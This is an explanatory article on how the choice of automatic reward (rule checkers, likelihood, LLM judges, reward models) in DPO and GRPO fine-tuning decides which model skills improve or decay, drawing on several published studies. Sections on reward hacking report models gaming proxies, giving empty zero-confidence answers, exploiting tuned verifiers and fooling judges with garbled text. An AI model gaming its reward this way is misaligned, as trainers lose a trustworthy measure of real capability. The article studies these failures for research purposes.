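# How the choice of automatic reward determines which capabilities fine-tuning improves

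## How an automatic reward changes a language model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A program generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, by learning to predict the next token across a huge body of text, largely from the web. A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with a pretrained Llama 3.1 model from Meta. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about state governors, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3, a fine-tuned model of the same size, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then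 stopped.

Fine-tuning is the further training that produces this change. The Tülu 3 recipe, as Lambert describes it, has three stages. The model first imitates about a million example answers, then trains on about a million pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and finally practices on about ten thousand prompts whose answers a program can check. After the imitation stage, training no longer requires somebody to supply good answers, only a way to tell better answers from worse, which a reward provides.

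An automatic reward is a score that a computer gives a model's answer without a human rating that answer. It is appealing mainly because a computer can score far more answers than people can. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by trial and error with no imitation stage. At each of 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. Over the run, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

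### Choosing between two answers: DPO

The simplest use of a reward is to sort answers into pairs before training starts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains on a fixed list of prompts $x$, each with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. In the original method human labelers did the choosing. A program or a second language model can do it instead, by scoring both answers and marking the higher-scoring one as chosen. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for this kind of training now come from a strong model's ratings. Once the pairs exist, the reward has done its work, and training lowers the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

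$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of answer $y$ since tuning began. It equals the log-probability under the policy $\pi_\theta$, the language model being tuned, minus that under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to its starting point. The loss falls when the log-probability of the chosen answer rises relative to that of the rejected one. Each gradient step, which adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer. The step is larger for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

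The DPO loss doesn't determine whether the chosen answer becomes more likely. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 while the rejected answer's has fallen by 3. The gap is 5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. If the chosen answer had instead fallen by 1 and the rejected answer by 6, the gap and the loss would be the same. Lambert notes that, in practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more. The lost probability goes to other text, possibly text that appears in neither column of the dataset. DPO also discards the size of a preference, so once answers are labelled chosen and rejected, it treats a pair scored 9 and 3 the same as a pair scored 6 and 5.

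### Scoring a group of answers: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the reward running throughout training. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed it as a cheaper form of an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with an average. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the reward gives each a score $r_i$. The advantage of answer $i$ is its distance from the group's mean score $\bar{r}$, in units of the group's standard deviation $s$:

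$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Every token in the answer receives that same number. The update then makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less probable. In full, training maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

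where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clipping stops an update from pushing an answer further once its probability has already moved by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the wanted direction. The last term is the KL penalty, of which more below.

The advantages depend only on how the scores within a group compare with one another, so adding ten points to every score, or doubling every score, doesn't change them. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. Rare successes are strongly reinforced. If one answer in 16 is correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 3.87 and each of the others about −0.26. Some later variants don't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives extra weight to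 prompts on which nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong.

DPO and GRPO are more alike than their formulas suggest. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of both, and of plain imitation, in the same form, as the direction that would make a token more probable multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 for imitation and depends on the reward for the other methods. The remaining difference is whose answers each method trains on. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) separates offline methods, which learn from a fixed collection, from online methods, which keep collecting fresh samples. Standard DPO is offline and GRPO is online. If a model picks up a bad habit during GRPO training, the habit shows up in the next batch, and training can reduce it if the reward penalizes it.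 Standard DPO can't correct a new habit this way because its training pairs are fixed.

### The cost of moving away: the KL penalty

The KL penalty is a charge that grows as the tuned model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The quantity behind it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average over answers that the policy itself writes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

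The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically, and it becomes large when the policy often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. Its weight $\beta$ varies widely. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where the trainers also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps instead of keeping the starting model throughout.

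The penalty protects the model by limiting how much it learns, so a heavy penalty can also prevent most of the intended improvement. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to obey checkable conditions such as word counts, and repeated the training with seven penalty weights from 0 to 0.05. They measured constraint satisfaction, the share of answers that meet the conditions, and response quality, a strong language model's 1-to-10 rating of how well an answer serves the request. The model hardly changed at the heaviest weight. Quality stayed at 3.98, its value before training, and constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

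Partly for this reason, some recent recipes leave out the penalty when a program checks the answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaving it out is riskier when the score comes from another neural network, which may be accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on.

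### The families of reward

A rule-based reward comes from a program that checks a condition. For the mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming problems it ran the model's code against test cases. Another check required the reasoning to sit between designated markers. When a request has several conditions, Yoon and colleagues use the fraction met as the reward, so an answer that meets three of four scores 0.75. The program often needs a known answer or a set of tests, and only what it checks affects the reward. In one test that Yoon and colleagues report, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro had to answer a request using exactly five numbers, and wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The rule gave this reply full marks, but three strong language models rated it 2.00 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer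 to the request without the condition.

With a reference-likelihood reward, the policy writes out its reasoning, and the score is the probability, or log-probability, that it then gives to a known good answer. This requires only the reference answer and no checker, so it can extend to questions whose answers are paragraphs rather than numbers. However, the score covers only the reference's exact wording, so the probability the policy gives to an equally correct answer in other words doesn't count toward it.

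An own-text likelihood reward needs no checker and no reference answer. It measures how probable, or how confident, the model's own output is. A common version is the mean log-likelihood per token,

$$\ell = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ after reading the request and all the earlier tokens. Perplexity, a more familiar measure, is $e^{-\ell}$, so a higher likelihood means a lower perplexity. Yoon and colleagues compute this quantity with the frozen starting model, given the request but not the added conditions, as a rough measure of how natural an answer is to the bare request. The formula contains no term for truth or usefulness. A correct sentence and a false one get the same score if the model finds them equally predictable.

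With a judge reward, a language model rates or compares answers, with or without a list of criteria. One judge prompt that Yoon and colleagues use asks for a single score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. In their training runs, the score only determined whether an answer earned a small bonus of 0.1, which required meeting at least one condition and scoring above that judge's average. The judge can be a stronger model or the untuned policy itself, and running either one adds to the cost of training. A judge is useful because its score can reflect almost anything in the text, but the score cannot reflect an error the judge misses. Judges also have biases, and Lambert mentions a known one in GPT-4 toward long answers and answers that resemble its own.

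A reward model is a network, usually a language model with an extra output layer, that learns from preference pairs to score an answer with a single number. Its training loss, $-\log \sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, falls as the score of the preferred answer $y_c$ rises relative to that of the rejected answer $y_r$. The preferences can come from a judge. For general questions, DeepSeek-AI had its own model, DeepSeek-V3, compare two answers four times in shuffled order, kept the pairs with a clear winner, and trained a reward model on 66,000 of them. A reward model trained this way learns the judge's preferences and is quicker to run, but it has to extrapolate to answers that the pairs don't cover.

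### One request, four answers

An invented example shows how much the choice of reward can matter. A user asks for an explanation, in at most 40 words, of why bridges have expansion joints. The policy writes four answers. Answer 1 explains in 38 words that steel and concrete expand in the heat and that the joint gives them room. Answer 2 reads "Bridges have expansion joints because bridges need expansion joints." Answer 3 is an excellent explanation but is 90 words long. Answer 4 discusses the general importance of bridge safety in 60 words.

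Three rewards score each answer in the group. A rule gives 1 to answers within the length limit and 0 to the rest. A judge, whose prompt mentions only the quality of the explanation, not its length, gives a score from 1 to 10. The own-text likelihood reward is the mean log-likelihood per token. Each reward's scores go through the GRPO formula separately.

| Answer | Rule | Advantage | Judge | Advantage | Mean log-likelihood | Advantage |
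|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short and informative | 1 | +1.00 | 8 | +0.78 | −1.4 | −0.82 |
| 2. Short and empty | 1 | +1.00 | 3 | −1.18 | −0.6 | +1.36 |
| 3. Long and excellent | 0 | −1.00 | 9 | +1.18 | −1.5 | −1.09 |
| 4. Long and vague | 0 | −1.00 | 4 | −0.78 | −0.9 | +0.54 |

In the judge column, for instance, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.55, so Answer 2's score of 3 becomes (3 − 6)/2.55, or about −1.18.

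The rule and the likelihood both reinforce Answer 2. The likelihood reinforces it more strongly than any other answer because a sentence that repeats its own words is easy to predict. The judge suppresses Answer 2 and reinforces Answer 3 most strongly. Answer 3 ignored the user's limit, but the judge wasn't asked to count words. The likelihood suppresses Answer 1, the only answer that does what the user wanted.

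DPO would turn the same scores into pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. If the trainer pairs the best and worst answers in each group, the judge's scores make Answer 3 the chosen answer and Answer 2 the rejected one, and the likelihood scores reverse them. The rule gives Answers 1 and 2 the same score, so it produces no pair from them. The scores are made up, so the reversal is not evidence about real judges or likelihoods, but it shows that two rewards can train one model in opposite directions on the same text.

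### What happens to the things a reward does not score

Under the rule, Answers 1 and 2 have the same advantage. One of them explains something and the other does not, and that difference contributes nothing to the update. There is an exact version of this point. Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal of maximizing reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and the ideal solution to that problem is

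$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Divide the formula for one answer by the formula for another with the same reward, and both the exponential and the constant cancel. If the starting model was three times as likely to write Answer 1 as Answer 2, the ideally tuned model is too. Where the reward is indifferent, the old preferences survive.

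Fine-tuning often changes qualities that the reward doesn't score, and the first reason is that they can correlate with qualities it does score. Suppose the reward checks only whether an answer fits a word limit. The starting model writes 100 answers, 50 thin and 50 substantial, and 40 of the thin ones fit the limit but only 10 of the substantial ones do. If training moves all the probability onto answers that fit, without changing their relative odds, the share of thin answers rises from 50% to 80%.

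Real training is also less precise than the ideal solution. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so when an answer happens to be correct, training reinforces its verbal tics and detours as much as the step that made it right. The same weights produce all of the model's text, so an update that improves one kind of answer can also change others. The KL penalty is the only term that limits these effects, and many runs set it very low or omit it.

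DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct final answers and correct formatting. During training, it began to mix English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which DeepSeek-AI attributes to pretraining data that contained several languages. For the successor model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance dropped slightly. One possible explanation is that mixing languages was weakly correlated with answering correctly, in which case the accuracy reward would have indirectly encouraged it. The drop could equally be the usual effect of adding a second goal.

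### Reward hacking

This kind of drift need not raise the reward. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Ackermann and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which captures what the trainers want but which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward used in training. They count trained reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges as proxies. In one run, they trained a small model on school mathematics using a judge that had access to the correct answers, but the model's true accuracy still collapsed once it had learned to produce answers the judge would accept.

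A simple way to detect a gap between a reward and the preferences it represents is to keep a second measurement out of training. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and tuned a language model against only the first. Both scores rose initially. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second, so the language model was by then learning the peculiarities of the first reward model rather than the preferences behind it.

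Whether Answer 2 is a hack depends on what the trainers wanted the rule to achieve. If they wanted a model that respects word limits, the rule measured what they intended, and the answer's emptiness is a side effect. The answer is a hack if they wanted a model that follows instructions, because it satisfies the rule without doing what they wanted. Arguments about whether a reward "works" are often disagreements about what it was meant to improve.

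### Where the views part

Researchers hold three views of automatic rewards. The first is that a model improves at what its reward scores, so the choice of reward decides which skills grow. The second is that the reward mostly brings out skills the model already has from pretraining, and quite different rewards may bring out the same ones. The third is that a single reward, the likelihood of a reference answer, can serve every task. Researchers disagree about whether changing only the reward changes which skill improves, whether likelihood can replace a checker or a judge without making the answers worse, and whether a tuned model solves problems that its starting model could not solve even in many attempts. The usual measure for this last question is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They also disagree about whether the reward or the training procedure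 is responsible when a model's answers become narrower.

Most of the controlled evidence on these points comes from studies of GRPO and its close variants, with much less from DPO. GRPO results may not hold for DPO, because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers and uses only the order of their scores.

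## The view that a model improves at what its reward scores

On this view, training improves a model at whatever the reward scores, while skills that no reward covers can decay. The decay is the more troublesome effect in practice, because a trainer who picks a reward for mathematics rarely intends to make the model worse at anything else.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper on teaching models to state how confident they are, contains an extreme case. In one run the only reward was the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the model's stated confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 therefore gets the maximum reward. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When the same reward applied only to the tokens in which the model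 analyzed its answer and stated its confidence, accuracy held up. This suggests that accuracy collapsed because the model could easily raise its reward by giving accuracy up, not merely because the reward ignored accuracy.

### Writing quality and constraints

Realistic rewards produce milder versions of the same effect. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on roughly 9,000 creative-writing requests. They used GRPO with eight answers per request and changed the reward from run to run. One run used a writing reward model trained on 200,000 pairs of texts in which people had picked the better one. Another used a constraint checker, which passed an answer only if it met every requirement in the request, such as a word limit or a set opening line. Two more runs combined these signals, one by taking their plain average and one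 by penalizing answers that failed the check.

Four benchmarks measured the results. On WritingBench, the language model Claude-4-Sonnet scores each text against five criteria specific to the request. WriteEval measures how often Claude-4-Opus prefers the tested model's text to a reference that human experts selected. ComplexBench uses questions to check whether an answer meets each part of a complicated instruction. IFEval uses a program to check requirements such as word counts on about 500 prompts.

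| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing reward model only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Constraint checker only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Plain average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| Penalty for violations | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

Training with the writing reward alone improved writing but made instruction following worse, while training with the checker alone made writing worse and raised the ComplexBench score by about nine points. The paper lists the writing-only run's WritingBench score as 6.35 in the text and 7.05 in a table. The lower figure would reduce the gain from 0.91 points to 0.21, but the score would still have risen, and the WriteEval score doubled.

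Longer answers caused part of the decline in instruction following. In the writing-only run, the average answer grew to more than 1,400 tokens, and the reward kept rising while the IFEval score fell. In one test, the model had to write a doctor's reply to a patient's thank-you letter, starting with a prescribed sentence. The writing-only model wrote a warm letter but left the sentence out. The people who labelled the reward model's training pairs had considered adherence to the request as well as style, so adherence had some effect on the reward, but evidently too little to stop the decline.

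A plain average doesn't reliably fix this. A beautifully written answer that breaks the word limit can still score above the group's mean, in which case GRPO reinforces it. Liao and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty $\delta$ from every violating answer and recalculate it for each group:

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers in the group, $k$ the number that violate a constraint, $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ the best writing score among the violators, and $\gamma$ a margin. In the paper's example, a group has three answers whose scores add up to 19, and one that breaks a constraint scores 8. The mean is 6.33, so without a penalty the violator would have a positive advantage. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$. This lowers the violator's score to 4 and the group's mean to 5, so the violator is one point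 below the mean. Of the two compliant answers, the good one stays above the mean and the weak one falls below it, so the reward still separates compliant answers by writing quality. If all the answers are violators, $n - k$ is zero and no penalty works, so the training discards such groups.

The penalty run beat the plain average on all four benchmarks. Some of that lead came from discarding uninformative groups, since a penalty run without this filter scored 7.34 on WritingBench instead of 7.93. Human raters comparing answers to 200 requests, with ties allowed, preferred the penalty run to the writing-only run 45.5% of the time and to the plain average 33.5% of the time. On three other models, the penalty beat the average in every comparison except ComplexBench for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where it scored 52.35% against 53.91%.

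The penalty run, whose reward also penalized breaking constraints, outscored the writing-only run on both writing benchmarks. The simplest version of the view doesn't predict this. It likely happened because the evaluators read each text as a response to a request, and a text that runs far too long or ignores half the request is a poor response however well it reads. The writing benchmarks may therefore partly measure constraint-following, which the reward treats as a separate skill.

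### A convention that no reward protected

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon v3.3, Gnani.AI's model for English and eight Indian languages. After an imitation stage, the model went through 40 steps of GRPO on four kinds of task: mathematics problems with known answers, output in a required data format, sequences of tool calls in a simulated workplace, and multiple-choice questions. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer, and the KL penalty was zero.

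The rewarded skills improved. Accuracy rose from 48.69% to 84.76% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 38.19% to 65.03% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The rewards for structured output and tool use also rose during training. But the score fell from 36.51 to 17.19 on XQuAD-Indic, a test in which the model reads a passage and a question in an Indian language and must give a short answer copied from the passage. The share of the model's answers that were in English rose from 8.7% before the GRPO run to 91.7% after it.

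The model may not have become worse at reading. Among answers in the right script, the score rose from 37.69 before training to 61.19 after. But this is weak evidence, because only 5.4% of answers were in the right script after training, and those could well be answers to the easier questions.

The language probably changed because completions in English earned more reward. In the training logs, they averaged 0.1681 more, with nearly all of the difference coming from the data-format and workplace tasks. The reward had no term for language, so it favored English only indirectly, through a correlation. Other unrewarded skills did not decline. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 51.35% to 61.27%, and translation quality on FLORES-IN more than doubled. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a skill that the reward does not score, but whether it does depends on what else earns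 reward.

The run also improved the mathematics score that its reward measured, but much of the gain came from the model formatting its answers correctly more often. The checker extracted the final answer from a box that the model had to draw with a formatting command. On the 5,000 MATH problems, the number of responses with a boxed answer rose from 2,911 to 4,612, while accuracy among the boxed answers rose only from 86.4% to 92.2%. Raj and colleagues attribute between 81% and 94% of the gain to boxing, depending on how they divide up the responses.

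A second run, which the company did not release, started from the same imitation-trained model. It added instruction-following tasks in Indian languages, a bonus of up to 0.3 for the share of the answer's words in the requested script, and a penalty for repetition. The XQuAD-Indic score rose to 50.44. Because several things changed at once, the rise can't be attributed to the language bonus alone, but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy the convention.

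The repair caused new problems. Rewarding only Indian scripts taught the model to answer English prompts in those scripts, so Raj and colleagues had to mix in English prompts. The new model also learned to make one tool call per turn, because its training tasks always returned a result after each call. On a test that requires several calls at once, its score fell from 69.5% to 0.5%, even though it made the missing call on the next turn in 95 of the 96 cases that the team examined.

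Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a case similar to Evon in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images as well as text, with rewards for reasoning only, and its performance on a perception task dropped by 7%. They propose mixing general tasks into the training throughout and shifting weight toward the objectives that are still improving or unstable. With this method, the model ended 2% above its starting level. They also point out that a KL penalty offers limited protection because the trainer computes it on the prompts of the current task. During training on mathematics problems, it limits how far the model's answers to those problems drift but does little to limit changes in how the model describes pictures.

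A model can lose even a skill that its reward scores. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports that models lose the ability to solve some problems in their own training set. Once all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, the problem stops contributing to the update. Updates from other problems can then weaken the skill, and the reward does not correct this until the model starts to fail on that problem.

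### When the reward is a judge

All four rewards in the released Evon run required a checkable result. To train on open-ended requests, Raj and colleagues built a judge from a 26-billion-parameter model and continued training the unreleased Indian-language model against it. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and the judge compared each answer with its neighbors in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. The judge read only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

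Scores rose by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, 8.8 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 5.8 on GPQA Diamond. These tests have checkable answers, so the gains don't just reflect a second judge's preferences. Some of the improvement may come from the model completing more answers, since it left fewer empty or incomplete on most of the benchmarks where the team tracked this.

The losses were just as large. On tests that expect a short span from a passage, the model lost between 24 and 38 points of F1, a score that combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that are in the model's answer. The right span still appeared about as often as before, but the model now put it inside a full sentence. If the reference is "1998" and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1998", the answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its five words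 matches, so F1 falls from 100 to 33. A person might well prefer the sentence, but it fails when a program has to copy the answer into a database.

The damage to translation was more serious. When the model was asked to translate into English, the share of outputs in English script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the source text instead. The reward for this run included a term for script consistency, so a missing criterion can't fully explain the drop. The term may have been too weak or wrongly scoped for translation.

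Because the judge never read the reasoning, the length of the reasoning drifted. Raj and colleagues tried to control it with a bonus for the shortest reasoning in each group. The mean length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept improving, so the score was no guide to whether the model was still reasoning. They then rewarded lengths near a target, but the reasoning still shrank by 60%, and the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition fell by more than 25 points. The version they kept penalizes only reasoning that exceeds a generous limit. These results are good evidence for the view's first claim, since length moved in the direction the bonus pushed it.

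An attempt to restore balance by mixing in checkable tasks failed for a mechanical reason. The plan was to take 70% of the prompts from the judge's pool and 30% from mathematics and multiple-choice problems scored as right or wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all 16 answers get the same score is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is negligible, but at $p = 0.95$ it is 44%. The training procedure discarded groups with identical scores, which removed 35% to 49% of the checkable groups and none of the judge's groups, since the judge had to rank the answers. The real mixture was therefore close to 80:20. The extra sampling also more than doubled the time each step took, and the team stopped the run after 30 steps.

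Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's next-token probabilities, worked better. Raj and colleagues had the judge-trained model write answers, and at each token they moved its probabilities toward those of the model before judge training. This recovered 81% of the losses across the six benchmarks where judge training had lowered scores. The model kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but only a third of its gain on GPQA Diamond. It also lost 2.6 points on IFEval and 4.8 on grade-school mathematics in Indian languages.

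The distillation prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no translation or short-span tasks, yet they brought back short answers. This suggests that the judge training had suppressed the old behavior without erasing it. When the team moved the weights further in the direction that the judge training had taken them, performance on short-span questions worsened by an additional 36% of the original loss on average.

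### The criterion and the scorer

Both rewards in *RLMR* came from neural networks, including the one that checked constraints. For that reward, Liao and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to list the requirements in a request and check them one at a time. The two rewards still pushed the policy in opposite directions, with the judge improving style and the constraint checker improving instruction following. So it may matter more which property the score is meant to track (the criterion) than whether a program or a network computes it (the scorer).

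*RLMR* can't settle this alone, because its two rewards differ in more than their criterion. One is a graded score learned from human choices, and the other is a pass or a fail. A proper test holds the training data and the starting model fixed and varies the criterion and the scorer separately. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *VerIF*. They trained the imitation-stage version of Tülu 3 on 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Code can check the hard constraints, which concern length, format or keywords, but checking the soft ones, which concern things like style, takes a language model. The table below reports results on IFEval and on CFBench, which covers a wider range of constraints.

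| What the reward scored, and how | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Hard by code, soft by QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Hard and soft by QwQ-32B | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Hard by code, soft by Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 71.0 |
| Soft only, by QwQ-32B | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Hard only, by code | 74.7 | 59.0 |

Having a language model instead of code check the hard constraints, with the criterion unchanged, lowered scores by 2.8 points on IFEval and 2.0 on CFBench. Dropping the soft constraints from the reward lowered them by 9.8 and 13.0 points, and left the CFBench score below its starting level. The criterion therefore mattered more in these results than whether a program or a model applied it.

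The choice of scoring model also matters. Replacing QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, with Qwen2.5-72B lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, about as much as dropping a whole class of constraints. The written criterion was identical in both runs, but the policy learns from the criterion as the scorer applies it, including the scorer's errors.

This may explain why the checker-only run in *RLMR* gained nine points on ComplexBench but slipped by 0.59 on IFEval, which is about three prompts out of 500 and effectively no change. Both benchmarks measure instruction following, but a program scores IFEval, whereas Yoon and colleagues list ComplexBench among the tests that language models rate. Liao and colleagues' checker was Qwen2.5-72B, which is poor at verifying hard constraints. When Peng and colleagues gave it pairs of answers in which one broke only a hard constraint, it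 picked the right answer 19.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for code. Both figures are low, presumably because a tie counts as a miss. The policy may therefore have learned to write answers that a language model judges compliant. Liao and colleagues' prompt has a field for separately computed word counts, which would weaken this explanation if they filled it in during training. The penalty run is also evidence against it, because that run used the same checker and gained more than three points on IFEval.

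Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison because the criterion is whether the final answer matches a reference. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. When a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected, the average reached 57.3. Both checkers improved the same skill, but the combined one improved it slightly more because rules miss correct answers in unexpected forms, recognizing only 86% of correct answers on average.

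The gap can be much wider when answers are matrices or piecewise functions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which a widely used rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Human labels agreed with the checker in 5.95% of these cases and with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, in 95.24%. These figures show where rules fail, but they are not overall accuracy rates, since every case was disputed.

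Scorers also differ in how they fail. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the answers that rules accepted were almost always correct, while language models that wrote out their reasoning before judging were easy to fool with empty characters or garbled text. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier to be more accurate on a fixed set of answers, the policy learned to exploit it during training. That policy's best average score was 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the untuned verifier. A scorer's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily a policy can exploit it during training.

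*RLMR* and *VerIF* don't report variation across repeated runs, so small differences in their results mean little. *RLMR* tested the single-reward runs on only one model, and its automatic writing scores come from the Claude family. The large reversals, such as a nine-point gain on ComplexBench alongside lower writing scores, are much harder to attribute to chance.

Two results in *VerIF* fit the view badly. Training only on soft constraints raised the IFEval score from 68.4 to 76.2, at least as much as training only on hard constraints, the kind IFEval checks. About 78% of the constraints in the data were soft, so the code-only reward used for hard constraints had fewer to score. Even so, the model trained on soft constraints improved on hard ones, which its reward never scored.

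In *RLMR*, general quality collapsed when the reward scored only constraints. Peng and colleagues' reward also scored only constraints, but the tuned Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, rose from 7.9 to 22.0. The score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained with the same reward on the same instructions, fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The most likely reason for the difference is what each model could already do when training began.

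## The view that reward mostly brings out existing skills

The opposing view is that a model acquires its skills in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly makes it use them more often. This would explain why the two models in *VerIF* responded differently to the same reward. The strongest support for this view comes from rewards that shouldn't improve a model's skills. If a model's mathematics score rises with a reward that contains no information about mathematics, the model can't have learned the skill from the reward.

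### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics-specialized model from Alibaba. Every run used the same training problems, 16 sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty. Only the rule for scoring an answer 1 or 0 changed. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

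| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The known answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untuned model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | The majority answer, using only problems where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer with something in the final-answer box | +13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect of rewarding incorrect answers is easier to explain, because many wrong answers come after mostly sound reasoning, and an answer has to be complete and readable to match any label.

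The difference between the rewards is larger on newer problems. On AIME 2024, the correct reward added 15.3 points, while the random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, the correct reward had a clear advantage, and the other rewards produced changes of −0.4 to +4.5 points.

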